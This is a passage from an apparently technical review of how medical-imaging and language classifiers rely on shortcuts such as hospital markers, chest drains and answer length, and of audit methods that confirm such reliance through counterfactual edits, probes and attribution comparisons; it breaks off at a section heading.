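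They concluded by elimination that shortcuts were the best explanation, but their list of alternatives was incomplete. *The Case for Local AI Development*, on detecting lung disease in former miners in southern Africa, attributes such losses in performance to differences in demographics, in how a disease appears and in imaging protocols. A network that relies only on the lungs can still do worse on films with unfamiliar contrast. Faulty outcome data can also lower a score. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* used cancer diagnoses from a regional registry, which could miss women diagnosed elsewhere. If the model correctly flagged such a woman, the test would count this as a false alarm.

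Zhang and colleagues later provided better evidence that the task itself did not cause the poor transfer. Besides the classifier whose AUC fell from 1.00 to around 0.6, they trained one on films from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals over the same months. Its same-site AUC was only 0.78, but it scored between 0.75 and 0.79 on the same three outside collections. A COVID-19 classifier can therefore transfer well when its training data do not separate the classes by source. The comparison also suggests that a same-site AUC near 1 was itself a reason for suspicion, because the disease is apparently not that easy to see on a chest film.

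### From the drop to the marker

The drop alerted the researchers to a problem, and they began looking for its cause with attribution maps, which are computed from the network's gradients. The method compares each film with a set of reference films and adds up how the output responds to each pixel along the path between them.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, but on one positive film the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and on another the map highlighted only the diaphragm. Across many films, the laterality markers stood out, as did arrows and other annotations that occurred only in the online collection. Janizek told the Allen School that a model might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems became clear only after looking at many.

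The researchers next trained image generators to turn negative films into convincing positive ones and vice versa. Such a generator must alter whatever distinguishes the two classes, including features spread over the whole image. The generators changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the generated films to the new class.

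This confirmed that the generators had changed features that mattered to the classifiers, but it could not show which ones, because lungs, markers and borders had changed together. The generators had also learned from the datasets without access to the classifier's internals, so their edits showed features in those data that a classifier could use but that this one may not have used.

DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited one feature at a time, beginning with the marker swap described earlier. Giving each film the other's marker raised the negative film's log odds from −13.86, a predicted probability of about one in a million, to −0.01, or almost exactly even. It lowered the positive film's log odds from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of almost 99%. The swap changed the log odds greatly for both films, but neither prediction crossed 50%, so a test that recorded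 only the diagnosis at that threshold would have missed the effect.

The shoulders tended to sit at the upper edge of the image in positive films and slightly lower in negative ones. The maps highlighted them only in the positive films, so the researchers suspected that the network's predictions depended on shoulders appearing in the top corners. When they moved the shoulders of a negative film up into those corners, its log odds rose from −11.24 to −4.77. This multiplied the odds by more than 600, though the predicted probability was still below 1%. Only four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same place had a larger effect.

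Inspection suggested which features the network might be using, and a behavioural test established that it used them. The researchers may not have needed inspection to find the marker, though. When they averaged all the films in each collection, the difference in markers was visible in the average images, which anyone with the data could have made without a model. The maps added evidence about which of the many differences between the collections the network responded to, and they seem to have been more useful for the shoulders, where few people would have thought to look.

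### Cues that carry over

DeGrave and colleagues also argued that the performance that remained at new hospitals might come partly from shortcuts. They trained separate networks to predict patients' sex and the view position from an X-ray, and these networks also worked well on X-rays from the other dataset. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore recognise both at a new hospital. If men were more often infected at both the original and the new hospitals, for example, the classifier could score better by recognising men, without detecting any disease.

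This experiment shows that networks can encode the cues, but not that the COVID-19 classifiers used them. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction for scanner, hospital and demographic information. A shortcut can raise the score at a new site only if the network still recognises the cue there and the cue is still linked to the label in the same direction. The experiment tested whether the network could recognise the cue, but not whether its link to the label held.

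The preprint's own figures show that the link between view position and COVID-19 reversed between the two datasets. In the mixed dataset, 40% of films in the negative source were taken from front to back, compared with 26% in the positive source. In the Spanish dataset, the shares were 4.7% for negative films and 58.1% for positive ones. A classifier that used only view position would learn from the mixed dataset to treat a front-to-back film as evidence against COVID-19. Calculated by the method used earlier for ranking patients by hospital, its AUC would be 0.57 on the mixed dataset (the average of 74% and 40%) and only 0.23 on the Spanish one. Relying on view position would therefore have made the drop larger, so it could not have helped the classifier pass.

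The case for patient positioning is stronger. The shoulder experiment showed that the network responded to it, and the average images suggested a similar difference between positive and negative films in both datasets. But the images are only a rough guide, because border brightness also depends on view position and on how a hospital processes its films. The researchers did not measure how much of the outside AUC came from positioning, though they could have estimated it by scoring only films with similar positioning.

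DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from detecting COVID-19. They attributed half of the performance to shortcuts that failed elsewhere, and some of the rest to shortcuts that carried over. This is plausible, but it assumes that shortcuts caused the entire drop in performance, and nobody measured how much the shortcuts that carried over contributed. Their broader warning that external validation alone may miss a faulty model doesn't depend on this estimate, because a shortcut that works at both sites can raise the model's score at both.

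The surviving performance may also be inflated because the Spanish positives and negatives came from separate collections. Any difference between those collections that resembled a difference in the mixed dataset would have raised the outside score. Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier, trained on a similar public compilation, on a Spanish collection in which the same 11 hospitals supplied both classes. It scored 0.61 there, and the Henry Ford model scored 0.79. The training data differed from those of DeGrave and colleagues, so the comparison with their 0.76 and 0.70 is loose, but it suggests that an outside dataset with the same design flaw as the training data is a lenient test. Such data are still in use. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports that almost all the tumour-free images in its public collection of brain scans came from a single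 source.

### Shortcuts that hospitals share

Some shortcuts, such as chest tubes, recur because hospitals treat patients the same way. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was trained to detect collapsed lungs but learned to look for the tube. According to *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, an earlier detector reached an AUC of 0.92 on data in which about half the X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a tube. The paper calls it conceivable that the detector used the tubes but does not test this.

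External validation would do little to expose a shortcut that works at every hospital. Suppose half of all patients with a collapsed lung have a chest tube to treat it, and no other patient has one. A model that detects only tubes would have an AUC of 0.75, the average of its 50% sensitivity and 100% specificity, at every hospital where this holds. It would miss every patient who has not yet been treated, and those patients most need the diagnosis.

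Other shortcuts may recur at new sites because they use features of the patients themselves. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, although experts could not see it. Many datasets may therefore contain features linked to race that a model could use. Their effect on a model's score at a new site depends on whether race and the diagnosis are related there as they were in the training data.

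A good average at a new site can also hide failures among some of its patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays in four collections and tested them on a fifth. Models that were more accurate on the training collections were generally more accurate on the fifth, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched the fifth collection for X-rays on which this pattern reversed. On 55,000 of its 71,433 X-rays, the models that were more accurate on the training collections tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.60.

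The researchers searched for films that showed the reversal, so finding it proves little by itself. To guard against a chance result, they chose the films using one set of models and checked the correlation on another. Randomly chosen films did not show the reversal, and neither did the films that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain it. The result is good evidence that a pooled score on outside data can hide systematic failures, but weaker evidence that shortcuts caused them, because the method does not identify the cue.

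*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) examines the datasets researchers use to test whether models transfer. It derives conditions under which a change of data reveals reliance on a shortcut, and shows that under those conditions, higher accuracy at the training sites no longer goes with higher accuracy at new ones. Most of the leading datasets it examines don't fit this pattern, because models that are more accurate at the training sites are also more accurate at the new ones. A model that does well on such datasets has probably not faced the kind of change that would expose its shortcuts.

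### Conclusions an auditor can draw

If the model's score drops clearly at a new hospital, its same-site score does not apply there, which may be reason enough to hold the model back at that hospital. To attribute the drop to a shortcut, the auditor has to check the labels, the mix of patients and the image quality, and then show that the model uses a particular cue.

A pass is informative about a particular shortcut only if the shortcut's link to the label was weaker at the new site. Suppose q falls from 0.95 to 0.50 and the test rules out a drop in overall accuracy of more than 0.02. Then w can be at most 0.02/0.45, or about 4%, provided the model's accuracy on the pathology, a, did not rise. Easier cases can raise a and so hide a shortcut. In the first example above, if q fell from 0.95 to 0.90 while a rose from 0.80 to 0.875, overall accuracy would stay at exactly 0.89. A pass gives hardly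 any information about shortcuts whose link to the label did not change, or that nobody has thought of.

Auditors can sometimes check the link between a suspected shortcut and the diagnosis before they test the model. To check contrast and sharpness, Zhang and colleagues altered one of these properties in half of a set of normal films and trained a network to tell the halves apart, so that it could learn nothing about disease. On the public compilation, these networks separated COVID-19 films from the others with AUCs of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. On the three outside collections they scored between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing. Those collections were therefore well suited to exposing a model that relied on contrast or sharpness. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* reports a similar check that takes less work: predicting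 heart attacks from the brand, software version, location and cart number of the ECG machine.

If every available hospital shares the shortcut, auditors can still test for reliance on it by changing the mix of cases. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) selects images from existing test data to build two sets, one where the shortcut and the label are unrelated and one where their relationship is reversed. In the reversed set, 95% of the images have combinations of shortcut and label that were rare in training. The classifier in the first example would score 0.62 on the unrelated set and 0.35 on the reversed set, where q is 0.05.

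Auditors can also report accuracy separately for cases where the shortcut agrees with the label and cases where it does not. The example classifier is right in 92% of the first group and 32% of the second, whatever the value of q, and the difference of 0.60 equals w. This method works even on data from the training hospital, but auditors need to know what the shortcut is and have enough cases where it disagrees with the label. At q = 0.95, a test set of 1,000 films contains only 50 such cases. The estimate of w also assumes that the disease is equally easy to see in both groups, which is doubtful for a cue such as a chest tube.

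In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues studied models that predict a tumour's genetic features from microscope images. Mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability, a pattern of DNA errors, so a model can predict the mutation by recognising the instability. This link comes from tumour biology and probably recurs in hospitals everywhere, so ordinary external validation is unlikely to expose the shortcut.

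The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. The models' accuracy fell substantially when they were tested within a single group, such as only tumours with the instability, where recognising the instability cannot help because every tumour has it. Some of the fall may also reflect harder cases within the groups, but a comparison with simpler information also suggests that the models rely on shortcuts. For some predictions, the models were right just over 80% of the time, while predictions based on the tumour grade that pathologists already record were right about 75% of the time.

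## Changing the input to see whether the prediction changes

Films in which a shortcut doesn't match the label are the most informative about a model, but there are often too few of them. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a public collection of chest X-rays for detecting collapsed lungs in which only 1% of the films show a chest drain without a collapsed lung. A counterfactual test creates such cases by editing existing films.

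### The steps of the test

The tester first defines a suspected cue precisely enough that two people would agree on whether an input contains it. The tester then adds the cue to inputs that lack it, or removes it from inputs that have it, and changes nothing else. The tester also makes a control edit to the same inputs, a change of about the same size and kind that does not involve the cue. For a hospital's marker, this could be a patch of ordinary background pasted over the same area. The tester then runs the model on every version and calculates the flip rate, the share of inputs whose prediction changes to the class associated with the cue when the cue is added.

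Suppose a tester pastes a marker onto 200 films that lack it, and the model's prediction changes from healthy to pneumonia for 46 of them. The flip rate is 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 29%. A control patch flips 6 of the same films, or 3%, so editing alone causes some flips. Because both edits use the same films, the tester can compare them film by film. If 42 films flipped only with the marker and 2 only with the control patch, the marker accounts for a net 40 flips, or 20% of the films. The standard error is √(42 + 2 − 40²/200)/200 = 0.03, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 26%.

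The flip rate can miss a large effect if few films cross the threshold, as with the marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues. Testers should therefore also report the average change in predicted probability or log odds.

This test works even when every available hospital shares the shortcut. The classifier in the earlier example, which follows a shortcut in 60% of cases, lost only 0.03 in accuracy at a hospital with similar routines. But if a tester adds the shortcut to films that lack it, the prediction moves to the shortcut's class in 60% of them, whichever hospital they come from. The result doesn't depend on how often the shortcut accompanies the disease, because the tester adds it whether or not the film shows the disease. The tester also doesn't need the correct diagnoses, only the predictions before and after the edit.

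### Edits that mislead

A flipped prediction is evidence of reliance on the cue only if the edit changed nothing else that the model uses. Pérez-García and colleagues found that one editing method left visible seams at the border of the edited area and another reduced the contrast of the film. A classifier might respond to the seam or the reduced contrast instead of the intended change.

An edit can also change both the disease and the cue. Image generators learn from the same skewed collections as classifiers, so a generator told to remove a collapsed lung may remove the drain too. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, warn that a generator meant to change only the shortcut may also change signs of the disease. Newer editors have the same problem. According to *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual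 Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), an edited film can satisfy the instruction but also show a change in another finding or a medical device in a new position. A generator that returns the film almost unchanged avoids these faults, but a stable prediction is then no evidence that the classifier ignores the cue.

To limit unwanted changes, Pérez-García and colleagues mark one area that the generator must edit and another that it must preserve. The generator may slightly adjust the rest of the film to avoid seams. They used this method to run the test in reverse, removing the disease and keeping the shortcut. A classifier that detects the disease should then change its prediction, unless it relies on the shortcut instead.

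| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test films | Accuracy on edited films |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, trained on positives and negatives from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, trained on positives and negatives from one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, trained on films that rarely show a drain without the disease | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, also trained to outline the collapse and the drain | 93.7% | 81.7% |

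All the edited films were meant to be free of the disease, so an accuracy of 5.5% means that the classifier still labelled almost all of them positive. Those labels would have been correct if the edits had left the disease in place, so the researchers trained the classifiers in the second and fourth rows as a check. Both classified most of the edited films correctly, so leftover disease is unlikely to explain the failures of the other two. Traces left by the editing are also an unlikely explanation, although two classifiers can respond differently to the same trace. The fourth classifier still lost 12 points, which the researchers attribute to some remaining reliance on drains, but imperfect edits could have the same effect.

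Weng and colleagues tested whether the measured effect grows with the classifier's actual reliance on the shortcut. They built three training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with enlarged hearts had a pacemaker. In the 50% set, pacemakers were unrelated to the diagnosis. They trained a classifier on each set, then used a generator to remove pacemakers from test films that showed one and add them to films that did not.

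| Patients with enlarged hearts who had a pacemaker | Fall in predicted probability after removing a pacemaker | Average change in either direction, all films |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 50% | −0.01 | 0.12 |

The effect did grow with the strength of the link. But the last classifier's predictions also moved by 0.12 on average, up for some films and down for others, although there was no reason for it to use pacemakers. An auditor who mistook that 0.12 shift for reliance on pacemakers would raise a false alarm. A control edit would show how much change to expect from editing alone.

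The direction of the edit can also matter. In a similar experiment with chest drains, adding a drain raised the predicted probability of a collapsed lung by 0.22 in the most skewed setting, while removing one lowered it by only 0.04. A tester who only removed drains would have concluded that the classifier hardly used them.

### From candidate cues to a causal check in text

Text is easier to edit cleanly than an X-ray, and a simple program can confirm that a word has been removed. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava released *UNMASK*, which uses these advantages to automate the whole test, including the search for cues. They tried it on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, which they had trained to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, contradictions contain more words such as "never" and "not"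 than other pairs do, so a model can often guess the answer from those words alone.

GPT-4o, a large language model, starts the search by reading batches of examples without their labels and proposing surface patterns that might reveal the label. It writes each pattern as a one-line program that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the researchers' software removed duplicates and faulty programs. The software ran these on 5,000 training examples and selected ten from those associated with a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part.

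A pattern in the data is not necessarily one that the model uses, so a screening test comes next. It considers only examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. To illustrate with invented numbers, take 200 sentence pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, and 1,000 other non-contradictions without a negation. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a contradiction for 80 of the 200 (40%) and for 200 of the 1,000 (20%). The overall error rate is 280/1,200, or 0.233, and the test statistic is:

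z = (0.40 − 0.20) / √(0.233 × 0.767 × (1/200 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 6.1

The difference is about six times its standard error, far above the 2.3 or so that UNMASK requires. All ten cues passed this screening for both models. But pairs with negations may be harder for some other reason, so passing does not show that the negation caused the errors.

For the causal check, GPT-4o rewrites each text to remove the cue without changing the correct answer. The one-line program checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a language model from another developer, checks that the answer still holds. If a rewrite fails either check, GPT-4o gets feedback and rewrites the text again. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure how much the probability of the suspected label falls. They count a cue as confirmed if the average fall is statistically significant and more than 3 percentage points.

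This causal check confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Four cues that passed RoBERTa's screening failed the check, so screening alone would have overstated that model's reliance on shortcuts. The largest effect, a fall of 15 points, came from reducing the number of words the two sentences shared.

A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites kept the correct label. The main experiments have no matched control edit, but a test on film reviews partly makes up for this. Words such as "superb" and "terrible" are legitimate evidence of whether a review is favourable. Removing them while preserving the review's opinion changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average, and the check confirmed none of the 13 cues tested. This suggests that rewriting a text does not by itself change the model's predictions much, at least on that task.

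A cue can fail this check because there is too little data to confirm it. The cue most strongly associated with its label paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It failed for both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. However, they had only 27 usable pairs, too few to settle whether the models use this cue, and the average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two cues they confirmed.

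A confirmed cue isn't always a shortcut either. On a dataset of online comments, the check confirmed all ten cues for both models. Removing references to race or religion lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by more than 40 percentage points, which is clearly improper reliance. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67 points, but an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. These effects are upper limits because each rewrite removes all the confirmed cues in a text at once.

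### Attributes that no edit can isolate

Testers cannot change a patient's age in an X-ray and keep everything else the same, because age affects the bones, heart and lungs as well as the risk of disease. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown and colleagues (2023) therefore alter the model instead of the image.

Their models have a shared part that turns an image into features, followed by one output for the diagnosis and another for age. During training, errors in the age output also adjust the shared part. Multiplying these adjustments by a positive number makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative number makes them carry less. The researchers trained 125 models, using 25 multipliers with five random starts each. They then measured how accurately a probe could predict age from each model's features, so the method is partly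 inspection. They also measured unfairness, as how much a model's error rates change with the patient's age.

The table gives the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness. The researchers treat a significant positive correlation as evidence of a shortcut. The enlarged-heart models used race instead of age.

| Diagnosis | Attribute and training data | Correlation | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
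| Fluid around the lungs | Age, original data | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age, patients with fluid 11 years older on average | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age, balanced between the classes | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race, original data | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age, original data | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The second and third rows are a good check on the method, since the correlation rose when the researchers strengthened the link between age and disease and vanished when they removed it. The approach also suits attributes that are legitimately related to the diagnosis. Older patients have a higher risk of many diseases, so a model may be right to respond to age. Brown and colleagues count an attribute's influence as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving accuracy. Some models for detecting enlarged hearts were fairer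 than the original and just as accurate, so encoding race had added little to the original's accuracy.

The acne result shows how easily a yes-or-no verdict can change. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The models encoded age, and they detected acne less well in older patients. Because the correlation was not significant, the researchers looked to other causes, such as a condition looking different in different groups. But the correlation was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that they treated as evidence of a shortcut. The P-value also depends on how many models they trained, so training more could have made the same correlation significant.

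Shortcut testing requires the training data and enough computing power to train many models. It also assesses a training procedure rather than a single finished model, so it is more useful to developers than to hospitals.

### Letting an agent choose the stress tests

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, an agent based on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet that decides which conditions to simulate in a stress test. The agent asks the user where the clinical model will be used and what kinds of error matter most. Two copies of the language model then debate which performance measures to use and which changes to simulate from a catalogue of 22, including image compression, small rotations and variation in tissue staining. The software applies the chosen changes to a sample of the user's images, and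 the agent writes a report. An audit takes under ten minutes on a laptop and costs less than $0.50.

Kuhn and Buettner tested a leading melanoma classifier with ModelAuditor, specifying that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness lowered its sensitivity, the share of melanomas it detected, from 0.59 to 0.47. The classifier also did best with centred, slightly magnified lesions and was overconfident. Its AUC fell by more than 15% on photographs from another collection, which had uneven lighting and off-centre lesions. This fall is consistent with the audit but does not confirm each suspected cause, because the photographs differed from the training images in many other ways.

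The agent's written reports need checking. The agent told users that the classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means it would miss more than half.

The audits also recommended changes to training, such as varying the colours of tissue images. Retraining classifiers of tissue, chest X-rays and skin lesions with these changes recovered 15–25% of the performance they had lost on outside data, more than a standard set of random image changes did.

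These stress tests are better at finding fragility than shortcuts. A classifier that relies on chest drains could pass the tests for all 22 changes, because the drain remains visible in a darker, noisier or slightly rotated film. Kuhn and Buettner note that simulated changes can never cover everything and recommend monitoring models after deployment.

### Question sets and tool outputs

Shortcuts can also inflate the scores of language models that answer medical questions about images. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 7,706 multiple-choice questions in six sets. They first withheld parts of each question from a panel of openly available models.

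| What the models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and answer options | 62.6% |
| Question and answer options | 54.0% |
| Image and answer options | 43.8% |
| Answer options only | 29.7% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 22%. Part of the 54.0% accuracy without the image is legitimate, since a patient's history can suggest a diagnosis. The 29.7% accuracy without the image or the question is harder to explain without shortcuts. Wang and colleagues edited the answer options to find out what the models were using.

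One suspected cue was length, because question writers often make the correct answer the longest. In 306 questions, the researchers lengthened one or two wrong options and left the correct one alone. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 5.6 to 7.6. The models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong ones 2.9 points less often. If the edits had just made the questions harder, the extra errors should have been spread over all the wrong options. A longer option may also sound more plausible, so the researchers tried shortening the correct answer as well. Models that saw only the options then chose it 6.8 points less often. For 21 questions whose text stayed the same, the change was 0.3 points, which rules out random variation between runs as the main cause.

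The researchers accepted an edit only if it preserved the medical content and left one best answer. Medical experts reviewed a sample of 150 edits to the answer options and judged 142 valid. Some cues could not be edited out safely. For example, the images in nine questions showed a medical device that gave away the diagnosis or an earlier treatment. Removing it would have altered the medical evidence, so the researchers preferred to exclude such questions.

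They also assembled a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts, on which accuracy without the image was only 5.2%. This is well below chance, which suggests that they removed questions that models had answered correctly without the image, including some lucky guesses. Models not used in the selection may score higher.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, found a more complete failure. They trained a language model to predict whether an immune-cell receptor binds to a particular protein fragment, using the outputs of five analysis programs. It reached an AUC of 0.814 on fragments unlike those in its training data, while a model without the programs' outputs did no better than guessing. This looked like evidence that the model could interpret biological data.

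To look for shortcuts, the researchers trained a separate simple text classifier on each program's output. One output predicted the label with an AUC of 0.64, and the predictive text was part of a file name containing the catalogue code of a protein structure. When they replaced every such code with a placeholder and reran the language model, its AUC fell to 0.497. As a control, they replaced the sequence of the protein fragment instead, and the AUC stayed at 0.815.

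The control showed that replacing text does not in itself disrupt the model. It also showed that the model predicted binding equally well without the fragment's sequence, which is hard to explain if the model was reasoning about biology. The test on unfamiliar fragments had missed the problem because the codes in it were still linked to the label.

### Who proposes the cue

A counterfactual test can only examine a cue that someone or something has proposed. In *RadEdit*, people study the training data and the model to predict how the model might fail. ModelAuditor chooses from a list that people wrote, and many of the cues Wang and colleagues tested are flaws long known to experts on exam writing.

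Automated searches have reduced this dependence, mainly for text. Liu and colleagues did not need to suspect file names in advance, but they had to search each program's output separately. When they combined all five outputs, the same classifier did no better than guessing, because there was too much irrelevant text for it to pick out the codes.

UNMASK proposes cues as well as testing them, which cost $9.54 in language-model fees on the sentence-pair task. On the online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava compared it with a simpler search for single words associated with the toxic label. That search returned ten insults but no terms for the eight identity groups that people had annotated in the dataset. UNMASK found terms for six of the eight, missing only "male" and "female". On the sentence pairs, it mostly rediscovered biases that researchers already knew, which is reassuring about its accuracy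 but weak evidence that it can find unfamiliar ones.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. On one part of a dataset used to evaluate models that score chatbot answers, none of UNMASK's 95 candidates survived. There may have been no shortcut, or there may have been one that a one-line program cannot express, such as topic or writing style. Searching this way is harder still for images, because few people could write a short program that detects where a patient's shoulders are in an X-ray. Testers of image models therefore still rely largely on knowing how hospitals produced the data, or on inspecting the model, to decide what to edit.

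## Inspecting the inside of a model and confirming what is found

Inspection can suggest cues that nobody thought to edit. What it finds remains a candidate until a change in the model's outputs confirms it.

### From internals to a confirmed cue

The auditor first chooses a set of inputs, which should include cases where a likely cue appears without the disease, or the disease without the cue. If every sick patient in the set has a chest drain, the model's internal responses to drains and to disease will be hard to tell apart. The auditor also sets some inputs aside, so that a cue suggested by the other inputs can be confirmed on new ones.

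Next, the auditor runs the model on these inputs and records internals such as activations, gradients or attention weights. Software uses these to score each candidate, which may be an image region, a named concept or a component of the model, and ranks the candidates across all the inputs. A ranking over hundreds of images is more reliable than a few striking heat maps, since those may only reflect which images the auditor happened to open.

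In a long list of candidates, some will score high by chance. If an auditor tests 10,000 concepts at the usual 5% level and the model uses none of them, about 500 will still look significant. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each concept must reach p < 0.000005. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also discards some real cues with modest effects.

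Finally, the auditor tests whether the remaining candidates affect the model's outputs. One way is to edit the cue in the input and compare the effect with that of a control edit, which tests whether the model uses the cue. The other is to alter the component that seems to carry the cue, which tests only whether the outputs depend on that component.

### Attribution maps compared across a dataset

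A heat map of one X-ray cannot show whether a model relies on patients' sex, because people do not know which parts of the image reveal it. OSCAR, the method introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, instead compares three models: the one being audited, a balanced model that learned the same diagnosis from data in which sex and disease were unrelated, and a model that predicts sex. If the audited model relies on sex, the image regions that influence its predictions should match the sex model's more closely than the balanced model's regions do.

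The software divides each attribution map into regions, averages the values in each region and ranks the regions from most to least important. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one profile per model. Any two chest X-ray models will have somewhat similar profiles, because both concentrate on the chest. OSCAR therefore calculates a partial correlation, which removes the similarity that the balanced model accounts for:

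partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between the profiles of the audited model and the sex model, and r₂ and r₃ are their correlations with the balanced model's profile. Suppose r₁ is 0.8. If r₂ and r₃ are both 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.55/0.75, or 0.73, which suggests reliance on sex. If they are both 0.9, the partial correlation is −0.05, and the similarity is only what any model for this task would show.

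The researchers tried the method on models they had trained to take a shortcut. In their chest X-ray data, all but 50 of 10,000 training images showed either women with fluid around the lungs or men without it. They skewed hair colour and gender in the same way in photographs of celebrities, and built a smaller, similarly skewed set of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. They also trained a probe on each model to see how well the model encoded sex or gender.

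| Task (network) | Partial correlation, skewed training | Probe AUC, skewed training | Probe AUC, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour (ResNet50) | 0.96 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Hair colour (InceptionV3) | 0.85 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| Fluid around the lungs (ResNet50) | 0.91 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Fluid around the lungs (InceptionV3) | 0.79 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Alzheimer's disease (ResNet50) | 0.89 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

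In four of the five rows, the probe barely distinguished a model that relied on the shortcut from one trained on balanced data. The partial correlation did better, falling towards zero for the chest X-rays and below zero for the photographs as the researchers added training images that broke the pattern.

This trend is better evidence than the method's p-values. The software calculates those by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and counting how often a shuffle produces a correlation as large as the observed one. Neighbouring regions usually have similar ranks, and shuffling destroys that similarity, so the p-values probably overstate the significance.

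A correlation between maps is only a candidate finding, so the researchers also intervened in each model's last layer of image features. They turned down the regions that contributed most to the correlation and turned up those that matched the balanced model. For hair colour, ResNet50's accuracy in its worst group, such as blond men, rose from 21% to 75%. When they applied the same adjustments to random places, accuracy stayed at 21% on average, which confirms that the regions mattered. For the chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose from 26% to 30% with one network and fell from 35% to 33% with the other, so the regions OSCAR identified in X-rays remain unconfirmed. The researchers suggest that signs of sex are spread over much of an X-ray and overlap with signs of disease.

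OSCAR requires the auditor to name the attribute, obtain labelled data and train two more models. It also assumes that the same region shows roughly the same body part in every image.

### Probes at every layer

A network processes an image layer by layer, and the layer at which its prediction becomes confident may hint at which features it is using. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts found that networks picked up noise spread over the whole image in early layers and a small red square in later ones. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tests for the same pattern with real shortcuts in MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text.

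Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image network, one after each of its 16 blocks and one at the end, and trained each probe to detect collapsed lungs. They measured a probe's confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5. Confidence stayed low until block 13 and then rose, most of all for patients with a collapsed lung and, among patients without one, more for those with a chest drain. They interpreted this as a sign of a localised shortcut, the drain.

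The evidence is weak. Confidence also rose at block 13 for patients who had a collapsed lung and no drain, so the late rise may only show where the network detects the disease. Only the gap among patients without the disease points specifically to drains, but that gap is ambiguous because distance from 0.5 does not show whether the probe wrongly predicted disease or correctly predicted its absence.

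The final probe's AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. If both groups contained sick and healthy patients, as seems likely from the published counts, this gap is weak evidence for or against reliance on drains. A model that detected only drains would give everyone within a group the same score, so its AUC would be 0.5 in both. The drain labels were also unreliable. The researchers looked at five images that an automated system had labelled as having no drain, and three showed one.

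Pedersen and colleagues also examined scanners, using a Spanish dataset. Confidence rose as early as block 3, which would be consistent with a cue spread over the whole image, such as scanner noise. But one of the two scanner groups had only four patients with a collapsed lung in the test set, and its images also carried an "R" marker in the corner. They acknowledge that they could not tell from the curves which kind of shortcut was involved. They did not edit any drains or markers, so they identified possible shortcuts without confirming them.

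### Ranking thousands of visual concepts

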